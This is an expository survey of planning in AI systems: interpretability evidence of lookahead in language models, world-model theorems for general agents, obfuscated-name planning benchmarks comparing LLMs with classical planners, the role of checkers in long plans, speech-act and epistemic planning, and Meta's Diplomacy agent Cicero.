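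Hanna and Ameisen define a model as planning when its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. They tested this with sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" reliably, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the larger models, activations for "accountant" appeared before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had chosen the wrong article.

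This is planning two words ahead. On rhymes, the same models often identified a suitable word early but seldom adapted the rest of the line to it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap in a wider range of models. They trained probes at the line break in three model families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes could often predict the coming rhyme. They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the new line to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, patching had almost no effect at the line break but a strong effect at the last word of the first line. Those models were still relying on the word they had to rhyme with, although the probe results alone would have suggested that they had a plan.

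Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads. Patching all five switched the rhyme 46% of the time, while patching the top three did almost nothing. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, so testing heads only one at a time would have missed the mechanism.

*What's the plan?* describes simpler steering methods that could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. The models therefore use information about a coming word, but that information may be only the sound the word must have. Steering shows that a model is working backwards from a goal word only if it also changes the words leading up to it. This kind of planning became stronger with size among the Qwen models. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of those tested, so these results don't set an upper limit on how well models can plan.

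### Changing the goal

The Sokoban experiments changed the agent's route but not its goal. A better test of Wentworth's view would be to find where a network represents its goal, insert a different one, and see whether the network makes good plans for the new goal. If it used the same parts to plan for many goals, including some rare in training, Wentworth's prediction would be correct. If each kind of goal depended on different parts, or if the network planned well for inserted goals only in familiar situations, the evidence would favour Vendrov.

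The experiment with 25 poems is a small version of this test, since the researchers inserted a new ending and the model usually wrote towards it. But every goal was a word at the end of a line, and a general planner would also have to accept other kinds of goals.

Researchers could also test the formula of Hubinger and colleagues by training networks of the same size, with the same total training effort, on anything from a few kinds of task to thousands. If inner search depends on the variety of tasks, it should become more common as the number of kinds grows. The work on language models doesn't test this because it compared models of different sizes.

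## Whether a general planner must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must know, in some form, what its actions lead to, even if it never searches. An experimenter can work out roughly how likely each action is to have each result by giving such an agent different goals and watching what it does. MuZero has a world model because its designers gave it one to train, but a policy that only has to pick good actions has no obvious need for one, and Brooks thought a robot could usually look at the world instead of relying on a model.

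### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and responds in the same way to the same goal and history.

The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal of *depth* n is a sequence of n such subgoals. "Get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has depth 2. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer.

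The *failure rate* δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every probability P, with an error of at most

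√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a result that occurs half the time (P = 0.5), this gives:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must therefore have fairly accurate knowledge, if it can handle long enough goals. Rare results are an exception. When P is 0.01, the error at depth 101 can be 0.014 even with no failures, so an agent may meet this standard while acting as if the result never happened, like a cook who doesn't know that tea towels sometimes catch fire.

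### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a burner lights 70% of the time when the agent turns the knob. An experimenter gives the agent an either-or goal. It can press a red button, try the burner ten times and have it light at most *k* times, or it can press a green button, try the burner ten times and have it light more than *k* times. The agent can't affect how often the burner lights, so its chance of success depends on which button it presses:

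| *k* | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with green | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The experimenter raises *k* one step at a time and notes when the agent switches from green to red. A perfect agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7 in 10. An agent with a failure rate of one half might switch at 6, 7 or 8. If it switched anywhere else, it would be choosing a button with less than half the other's chance of success.

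More attempts give a better estimate, just as more tosses better show whether a coin is fair. Each attempt takes two subgoals, one for going to the burner and turning the knob and one for the result. The button adds one subgoal to the total, so fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101. The experimenter can recover the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and result.

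### Agents with narrower goals

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit on the error. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that no other method could do better for an agent that aims only at the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If the left knob lights the burner more often than the right one, the agent should turn the left knob whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability.

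An agent can also look far ahead but have only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much the best policy for a single reward function reveals about the environment. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits

With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, just enough to record one action per state. A full description of that environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent built for one purpose may encode only a small part of its environment. Richens and colleagues can prove that an agent has a complete model because they require it to be good at many different goals.

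### Recovering models from agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps each. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked quite well. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

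| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Going beyond depth 50 helped little, probably because the method had already recovered most of what the agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action an average of 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is close to the smallest errors in the table.

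However, all these agents had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The recovery method did find that model from the agents' choices alone, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent built without a world model acquires one.

### Whether one failure rate can cover every goal

Researchers call an agent *model-free* if its designers gave it no world model to learn or use. Richens and colleagues also presented their work under the title *General agents need world models*, and on that poster they summed up one consequence as "No model-free path to AGI". They argue that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, so designers might as well work on the model directly.

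In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to assuming that an agent has one failure rate for all goals. They proved that no failure rate below 1 holds at every depth for an agent that is less than perfect and chooses its actions from only the current state and the goal. Small shortfalls compound over a long task, so even an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 1,000 independent parts almost always fails at the whole. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but it weakens the claim that a poor agent must have a nearly perfect model if it can handle long enough goals, because poor agents that can handle such goals may not exist.

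Lu and colleagues think real agents know some parts of their world well and others badly. A program that shops online may depend on one step, such as logging in, and never need to know what most of the other buttons do. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals that require either exactly *r* successes or exactly *r* + 1. With 50 attempts and no failures, the error is at most about 0.01, compared with 0.07 from the original formula. However, their algorithm needs the true value of a probability to certify that an agent knows it, so it can be used to check an agent's knowledge but not to learn about an unfamiliar world.

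*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent with an average failure rate of 3% on such goals succeeds 77.6% of the time, which is 3% below the best possible. It must therefore pick the worse option in only 4% of cases, so its choices still reveal what it knows. This helps to explain why the experiment worked with agents that failed completely at some goals. However, the guarantee is also only an average, so the agent could be badly wrong about a few transitions that matter.

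Nayebi's result covers agents that choose partly at random, which the original theorem excluded. Cifuentes (2026) extended the worst-case version to these agents in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but only for failure rates below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between red and green always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

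### When the agent can't see everything

Real agents rarely see the whole state. Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds when part of the state is hidden, as long as the goals refer to the true state. Even if every state looked the same to an agent, it would need to know the probabilities to choose between the two buttons, although it could achieve a goal without knowing that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent could be optimal in that world without knowing any of the probabilities.

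A better question is therefore whether the agent can predict what it will observe. Nayebi shows that simple bets are not enough to answer it. An agent that has to bet on whether a covered pan will boil over should bet yes if the chance is 60%, and also if it is 90%. The experimenter can instead let the agent choose between betting that the pan will boil over and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers that bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it acts as if the chance is between 70% and 80%.

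Nayebi also proved that such an agent needs memory. For example, two covered pans may look identical even though one has been on the heat for ten minutes and the other has just come out of the cupboard. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish these cases must bet badly in at least one of them, but only if its tasks include bets that depend on the difference. The agent therefore has to keep track only of what its tasks require.

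In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav found another way to extend the theorem to POMDPs (Markov decision processes in which the agent can't see the full state). They assume that the environment can be reset, so the experimenter can recreate the same history and question the agent again. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must then contain a model that predicts its observations. Accepting a reset that only comes close to the original situation adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of trials needed.

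The original proof makes another strong assumption, that every state can be reached from every other, because the agent has to keep returning to the same state. This assumption fails when an action can't be undone, such as burning dinner. Resets suggest a way around it in games and simulations, which can be restarted.

### Whether the test goals are too much like questions

The goals in the proof are unusual, such as having a burner light at most six times in ten, and Harwood and colleagues say that this class of goals "feels unnatural". Cifuentes points out that in his version with hidden states, the best agent makes one careful choice at the start and then moves at random until it reaches the right place. The only skill it needs is working out which of the two results is more likely. On this reading, the experimenter is using a goal to ask the agent about a probability, so it is less surprising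 that a good answer reveals that probability.

Moving at random works because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes suggests that the theorem might fail if agents also had to be quick, since the best choice would then depend on travel times as well as on the probability in question. This question is still open, and it matters for planning because most real goals have deadlines.

Richens and colleagues could reply that a fully general agent should manage strange goals as well as ordinary ones. They also expect that many other sets of simple tasks would prove the result. Cifuentes found a set with much simpler goals, such as one success or ten failures in a row, but these goals are still bets on how often something will happen. A theorem based on ordinary tasks like cooking or making deliveries would be stronger evidence that useful agents need a detailed model.

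### Containing a model and planning with one

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could act from a lookup table without ever looking ahead. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the table could list the right button for each of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and result and each of 50 values of *k*, which makes 100,000 entries. About 400 more would cover how to get from any state to any other. An experimenter could still recover the whole world model from this table.

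But a table can't cover every goal. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a fully general agent would have to work out some of its responses when it gets the goal. Storing 1,900 probabilities and planning with them would be a compact way to do this. General rules might also work in some domains, as they did for the policy that restacked 488 blocks. The theorem doesn't show which of these methods an agent uses, because it covers only the agent's behavior. To find out whether an agent uses a model to look ahead, researchers have to examine and change its internal activations, as they did with the Sokoban and chess networks.

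The theorem is therefore good evidence that a general agent must know something about the consequences of its actions, but it doesn't rule out an agent that never searches. A planner with a perfect world model could still have 10²⁰ sequences of actions to choose from, and the theorem can't explain how it would choose a good one in the time available, because it assumes that the agent already succeeds at its goals.

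## Whether planning skill carries over to unfamiliar problems

A general planner has to handle problems unlike those it learned from. The learning-based planners described so far could do this only in part. One learned policy could restack far more blocks than it had practised with, but the PushWorld policy, without search, failed most of the levels that needed new solutions.

Language models are the clearest test because people can give them any goal they can describe. The same model can plan a wedding, a delivery route or how to restack some blocks. But its training text contains an enormous number of plans, so a good answer may be a new plan or an old one with the details changed. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which is more common.

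### The case for outside checkers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is a leading sceptic of language models' ability to plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that these models retrieve something resembling the plans in their training text, without working out whether the resulting plan will succeed. One reason they give is that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is, which they think rules out principled reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning does spend longer on harder questions, but Kambhampati and colleagues treat writing out the reasoning as a change to the prompt or the training.

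They also distinguish knowledge about planning from a plan that someone could carry out. A model can list what a wedding needs, such as a venue, food and guests. A plan must also keep the steps from interfering with each other, so that the caterers don't arrive while another party still has the hall, for example. Readers who never carry out the plan can easily miss the difference. The models' plans worked more often when the researchers relaxed the test problems so that actions no longer interfered.

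Their last argument is that models can't reliably check their own plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly et al.) tested this with GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and STRIPS planning. GPT-4 did much worse when it criticised and revised its own answers, and much better when a reliable outside program checked them. In the colouring task, it sometimes found a correct answer, failed to recognise it, and went on to a wrong one. Most of the outside checker's benefit remained even when GPT-4 was told only to try again.

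Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed that a language model should generate plans and outside programs should test them and return criticisms until a plan passes. Any plan that passes is correct, however unreliable the model is. But somebody has to write the checker, which is much harder for a task like planning a wedding than for stacking blocks.

### Problems with the names disguised

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning problems for language models. Its best-known problems involve restacking three to five blocks, and it includes disguised versions of them. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", a block with nothing on it has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". The rule for picking up a block becomes a rule that an object can be attacked only if there is harmony and the object has province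 and planet. In another version, all the names are random strings. Only the names change, so a classical planner searches exactly as before, but a language model can no longer rely on what it has read about blocks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) credits the idea to Drew McDermott, who had created a disguised domain called Mystery.

The early results supported Kambhampati. A later paper also titled *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-4 600 problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, repeated the test with o1-preview, the first OpenAI model to produce long hidden reasoning before answering:

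| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Telling GPT-4 how to translate the misleading names back into the ordinary ones raised its score only to 10%. The o1-preview model scored far higher, but its scores dropped on larger problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 problems that used ordinary names, had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps.

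Extra training on planning problems didn't remove the dependence on names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model trained on the ordinary blocks problems solved none of the disguised ones. The model tended to ignore the new rules and answer with the original actions, such as "stack". *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports a similar collapse on problems unlike those in training. A simple probe could still identify valid actions from the model's activations, so the model had kept some relevant information but no longer produced good plans with it.

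As of early 2025, classical planners were still well ahead of language models. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward on 93 problems from five domains. The two best models each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward failed on only two problems. All the models struggled with mixing cocktails and tidying a house, where the agent has to keep track of what it is holding and what is in the way.

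### Language models against competition planners

The comparison changed within a year, when Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested much stronger models on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (November 2025, revised 2026). They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest blocks task had 477 blocks, and some tasks needed plans of more than a thousand steps.

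Each model got the formal description of a task, two solved examples from other domains, and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't run a search program. The program VAL checked every plan. The models were compared with three planning programs: LAMA and the winners of two tracks of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planning program had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

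Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, 227 for DecStar and 204 for LAMA. GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the best of the classical planners, out of 45 tasks per domain. The last column shows where the model's written reasoning identified the disguised domain:

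| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names hidden | Identified when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Elevator | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| All | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

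These results refute the claim that language models can't plan by themselves, at least for problems of this kind. GPT-3.5 had solved none of the 360 tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with hidden ones.

The model's lead over the planners is less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with hidden names than with ordinary ones, so a difference of a few tasks may be chance. The three classical planners also have different strengths. Adding the highest planner score in each domain gives 253 tasks, so running all three on every task would solve at least that many and still take little computation.

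Planners did best on tasks with many subtasks that hardly interfere with one another, such as carrying passengers in an elevator or collecting samples with several planetary rovers. The relaxation that ignores what actions undo gives good guidance on these tasks but bad guidance in Spanner, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns. In Blocks, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the familiar method of unstacking everything first.

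### What hidden names leave familiar

Some models still depended heavily on names. Hiding them reduced GPT-5's total from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek R1's from 157 to 93. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was weaker than GPT-5 on the ordinary tasks, lost only 19 of its 161, so general strength doesn't fully explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14, but it also wrote much more reasoning when the names were hidden, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

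Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names more directly by replacing progressively more of the names in the same 40 blocks problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model about two years old by then, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. It never refused to answer, but as more names were replaced, more of its actions were malformed or impossible in the state where it used them. With only 40 problems, the true rates could be more than ten points higher or lower.

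A model that recognises a disguised Sokoban can apply what it has read about Sokoban. With names hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in the four domains it didn't identify and a net seven in the four it did. If recognition were the main reason for its success, it should have lost more in the domains it didn't identify. This is good evidence that it wasn't just recalling named domains, though a model may recognise a domain without mentioning it. Written reasoning is an uncertain guide to how a model reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal task.

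Changing the names in a problem also doesn't change its structure. All eight domains came from a public competition, and models may have learned general methods from thousands of similar puzzles. Hiding the names shows that a model can apply such methods without familiar words. A harder test would use a domain that required a method nobody had written about, or one whose rules the model had to discover by acting, as people often do in a new job.

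In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) propose that the newer models improved because developers trained them on many artificial problems whose answers a program can check. The model generates reasoning and answers, the program checks the answers, and training makes attempts that end in correct answers more likely. On this account, the outside checker is still essential, but it is used during training, and the model absorbs the results, much as AlphaZero's network absorbs the results of its search. The account fits the models' success on formal puzzles, whose answers a program can check. It also suggests that planning skill may carry over less well to tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

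### Cost and guarantees

A classical planner often solves one of these tasks in seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised processors to run. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues paid about $42 per hundred problems for o1-preview, which took 40 seconds on each ordinary blocks problem. Fast Downward took a quarter of a second on a personal computer and cost almost nothing. Prices have fallen steeply since, but a language model still does far more computation than a classical planner on a problem that both can solve.

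Unlike classical planners, the language models also returned some invalid plans, which Corrêa and colleagues had to discard using the validator VAL. Classical planners also still have a decisive advantage when the task requires a shortest plan.

A good planner should also notice when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 blocks problems impossible by adding a condition that contradicted the rest of the goal. The model o1-preview correctly called only 27 of them impossible and returned a full plan for 54. When the problems used random names, it also called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. This model is now old, but its results show why an agent can't treat a confident plan as proof that the goal is achievable.

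A language model can write the formal description of a problem and leave the planning to a classical planner, which combines flexibility with guarantees. *SokoBench* (2026) does this for Sokoban, using a program that checks whether the description is well formed and returns the result to the model. The plan is certain to solve the problem as described, but the model may have described the wrong problem. In *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026), Katz, Kokel and colleagues see a shift towards using language models to generate planners, which then run with little further help from the model. The heuristics that language models write as Python code are an example.

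Language models can also supply subgoals. In *Inspire or Predict?*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for a language model to help a classical planner with problems it couldn't solve in time. The model either used general knowledge to choose the next action or used knowledge of the domain to predict a state between the current one and the goal. Predicting intermediate states worked better, as one would expect if the main benefit comes from dividing a long search into shorter ones.

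### Small errors in long plans

A plan with one impossible step fails, so long plans require very low error rates. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is

pⁿ

If a planner gets each step right 99% of the time, a 20-step plan will be entirely right 82% of the time and a 200-step plan only 13%. For a 1,000-step plan to have an even chance of being right, the planner can make only about one error per 1,400 steps.

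Checking changes this completely, especially if it happens early. Suppose a planner gets 99% of steps right and a perfect checker is available. The checker can either look at the whole plan, in which case a failure means starting again, or look at each step as the planner produces it, in which case only that step needs repeating:

| Steps in the plan | Chance of success without checking | Average steps produced, checking whole plans | Average steps produced, checking each step |
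|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 24 | 20 |
| 200 | 13% | About 1,500 | 202 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | About 23 million | 1,010 |

An imperfect checker still helps a lot. If it catches 95% of the errors, the chance of completing the 200-step plan rises from 13% to about 90%. But this assumes the checker's mistakes are independent of the planner's. A model that applies a rule incorrectly when planning will probably do the same when checking its work, and then the check catches almost no errors.

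An agent that acts in the world can check a plan by trying it. If it plans to go through a door and the door is locked, it finds out immediately. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues built a simulator that gives a language model this kind of feedback. The model chooses one action at a time, sees the resulting state, and can restart from the beginning. An agent cooking in a real kitchen also sees the result of each action, but if it burns the onions, it can't return to the state it started from.

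On some tasks, the strongest models make errors in far fewer than one step in a hundred. GPT-5, for example, produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps. If errors were independent, a model would need an error rate of about one in 2,500 steps to have a 50% chance of getting a plan that long right. But the errors are probably not independent, because a model that has the right pattern for fetching one passenger can repeat it hundreds of times.

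Checking each step against the rules also can't catch a legal step that leads to a dead end. Sokoban allows pushing a box into a corner, so a checker that uses only the rules will accept that push. To reject it, the checker needs information about which states the agent can still reach.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning about single steps and reasoning about the whole problem are separate abilities in small language models. They tested models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what state follows, and others were about the whole problem, such as which facts can never become true or must become true at some point in every plan. The statistical model that best explained the answers multiplied the two abilities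 together, which means strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Under such a model, an agent with a 90% chance of getting the steps right and a 20% chance of seeing what is reachable succeeds 18% of the time.

Larger models and longer reasoning made single steps more reliable but hardly improved reasoning about which states can be reached. Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for listing visited states and known dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use the files properly were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning. If the strongest models have the same weakness, they could still reach dead ends even when they check every step. The experiment leaves open whether they do, since Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the one-way corridor in Spanner perfectly, but its score of 15 out of 45 in Sokoban suggests that it still had difficulty with dead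 ends.

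## Acting through messages to people and machines

Someone organising a conference carries out little of the plan in person. They write to a venue, order lunch and ask colleagues to give talks, and other people do the rest. A language model that can send emails can act the same way. A planner can treat what people believe and want as part of the state, just as it can with whether a pot is clean. But it can't see beliefs and desires directly, and the people it writes to have plans of their own.

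### A request as a step in a plan

The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle argued in the 1960s that speaking is a way of acting, since people can request, warn or promise by saying something. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) put this idea into a form that a planning program could use by giving requests and statements preconditions and effects, as STRIPS does for physical actions. The effects of requests and statements are on the hearer's mind.

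Suppose Ana is repairing a pump and needs a valve from a storeroom two floors down, where her colleague Ben is working. In their theory, her plan has three steps:

1. Ana asks Ben to bring the valve. The precondition is that she believes he can do it, and the effect is that Ben believes she wants him to.
2. Ben comes to want to bring it. The preconditions are that he believes Ana wants this and that he believes he can do it.
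3. Ben brings the valve. The preconditions are that he wants to and that he is able to.

Ana carries out only the first step. The second is separate because Ben may understand the request and still refuse. A planner finds these steps by working backwards from the goal of having the valve on the bench. If Ana thinks Ben is already bringing it, the second step is unnecessary and the planner leaves out the request. The theory therefore needs no special rule to explain why people don't usually ask for what is about to happen anyway.

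Statements work similarly. When Ana tells Ben that the pump is broken, he comes to believe that she thinks so, and a further step has to convince him that it is. A question is a request to be told something. To ask where the valve is, Ana must believe that Ben knows. She doesn't have to know the answer, so she can include the question in her plan and work out the rest of the plan later.

Cohen wrote a program that could construct most of the plans in the paper. Cohen and Perrault acknowledged that their account of persuasion was crude, because a hearer who believes he can do something wants to do it as soon as he knows the speaker wants him to. People adopt beliefs just as easily, so a speaker who lies could become convinced of the lie himself because the hearer believes it.

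### What asking saves

Suppose fetching the valve herself would take Ana 12 actions, such as calling the lift, getting a key and finding the right shelf. With ten options at each step, there are a trillion possible sequences. Asking Ben takes three steps, or 1,000 sequences. Ben still has to plan how to bring the valve, but he is standing near the shelf and might need only four actions, or 10,000 sequences. Together they have 11,000 sequences to consider instead of a trillion.

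Like a subgoal, a request divides the search into parts, but a second planner handles one of them. That planner may have done the task many times and not need to search. Ben can also do things that Ana can't, such as open a cupboard that only he has the key to.

The saving depends on how reliable Ben is. Suppose Ana could fetch the valve herself in ten minutes. Asking Ben takes one minute, and if he agrees, he brings it eight minutes later. If he forgets, Ana realises after 15 minutes and goes herself, so getting the valve takes 26 minutes in all. If she can do nothing else while she waits, asking saves time on average only if Ben is more than 94% reliable. If she has other work to do, asking takes only one minute of her time, so he needs to be only a little more than 10% reliable. An agent that depends on other people therefore gains a lot from having several tasks under way, if it can keep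 track of them.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To choose a message, a planner may have to consider what the hearer believes about the planner. Cohen and Perrault count how many levels of nested belief different situations require. Two people who knowingly disagree need two levels, because each has beliefs about the other's beliefs. A successful liar needs three, because the liar believes that the hearer believes that the liar believes the false statement. A hearer who sees through the lie needs four.

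In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander and Andersen (2011) represent what people know with a set of possible worlds. Each person has links between the worlds they can't tell apart, and they know a fact if it is true in every world they consider possible. For example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, and Ann may move it to a box while Sally is away. There are now two worlds, one for each place the marble could be, and they are linked for Sally but not for Ann. A planner that has watched this can work out that Sally doesn't know where the marble is. Young children often wrongly say that she does.

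Private messages can make the set of worlds grow without limit. In another of their examples, one of three people finds a car's lights on, which means the battery is flat. She can tell the second person, tell the third, or go and switch off the lights. When she isn't talking to one of them, that person can't tell whether she is at the car or talking to the other. If she tells the second person and then the third, the third can work out that the second knows about the battery. If she tells each of them again, the third knows that the second knows that the third knows that the second knows. Each further pair of messages adds two levels, but the group never reaches *common knowledge*, where everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

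A search in classical planning eventually runs out of new states, but it may never do so when agents reason about one another's knowledge. Bolander and Andersen proved that with as few as two such agents, no program can always decide whether a plan exists, even if every action changes only what the agents know. Like Bylander, they built a Turing machine out of actions. Each cell of the tape is a possible world, and the two agents' uncertainty links the worlds in a row. An action can change a cell or add a new one at the end. Bylander's tape had a fixed length, which kept his problem within PSPACE, but this tape can grow without limit. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts.

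A breadth-first search will still find a plan eventually if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Bolander and Andersen point out that a practical agent would give up after a reasonable time anyway. They also show that planning is decidable for one agent, and for several agents if everyone always sees which action has happened, because such actions never add worlds. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* lists cases of intermediate difficulty. If actions change only knowledge and depend only on plain facts, planning ranges from NP-complete to solvable with exponential memory, depending on how much observers can confuse one action with another.

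A conference organiser can make planning easier by announcing a room change at a meeting instead of telling each speaker separately. Emailing them all helps less, because nobody knows who has read the email.

Bolander and Charrier argue that agents can be expected to coordinate successfully only if they can reason about one another's knowledge, uncertainty and capabilities. This claim is too strong for routine cases. Someone can order a pizza without considering what the cook knows, because the shop has a standard procedure. Such reasoning is important when people have a motive to mislead each other.

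### Cicero

The board game Diplomacy is full of such reasons. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret, and reveal them together. A player usually needs help from others to advance, but no promise is binding. Meta's program Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues described in *Science* in 2022, played the game in ordinary English.

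Cicero has one part that plans and another that writes. In each turn it works roughly as follows:

1. From the board and the conversations so far, a network trained on human games predicts what each player will do.
2. A planning algorithm adjusts these predictions, since players also pursue their own interests, and chooses a move for Cicero that does well against them.
3. For each message, Cicero picks a pair of intended moves: its own, and one that it would like the recipient to make and thinks the recipient might well make.
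4. A language model writes a message that fits this pair. Other models discard drafts that are nonsense, contradict the intended moves or give away too much.

Cicero repeats the process as the conversation goes on, so a reply can change its plan.

The adjustment in the second step balances human habits against self-interest. It gives each move a probability proportional to

(probability that a person would make it) × e^(value of the move / λ)

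where λ is a number that sets how strongly Cicero trusts human habits. Suppose people in a neighbour's position attack 10% of the time and help 90% of the time, while an attack is worth 0.5 to the neighbour and helping is worth 0.3. With λ at 0.1, Cicero would expect an attack 45% of the time. A very large λ would leave the prediction at 10%, and a very small one would make an attack almost certain. Planning only from self-interest works badly in Diplomacy because people cooperate more than it predicts, and a program that expects everyone to betray it can't find allies.

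Meta's researchers trained Cicero's language model on about 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games. A program labelled each message with the moves it seemed to refer to. In 40 games against 82 people in an online league, Cicero averaged more than double the other players' score and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

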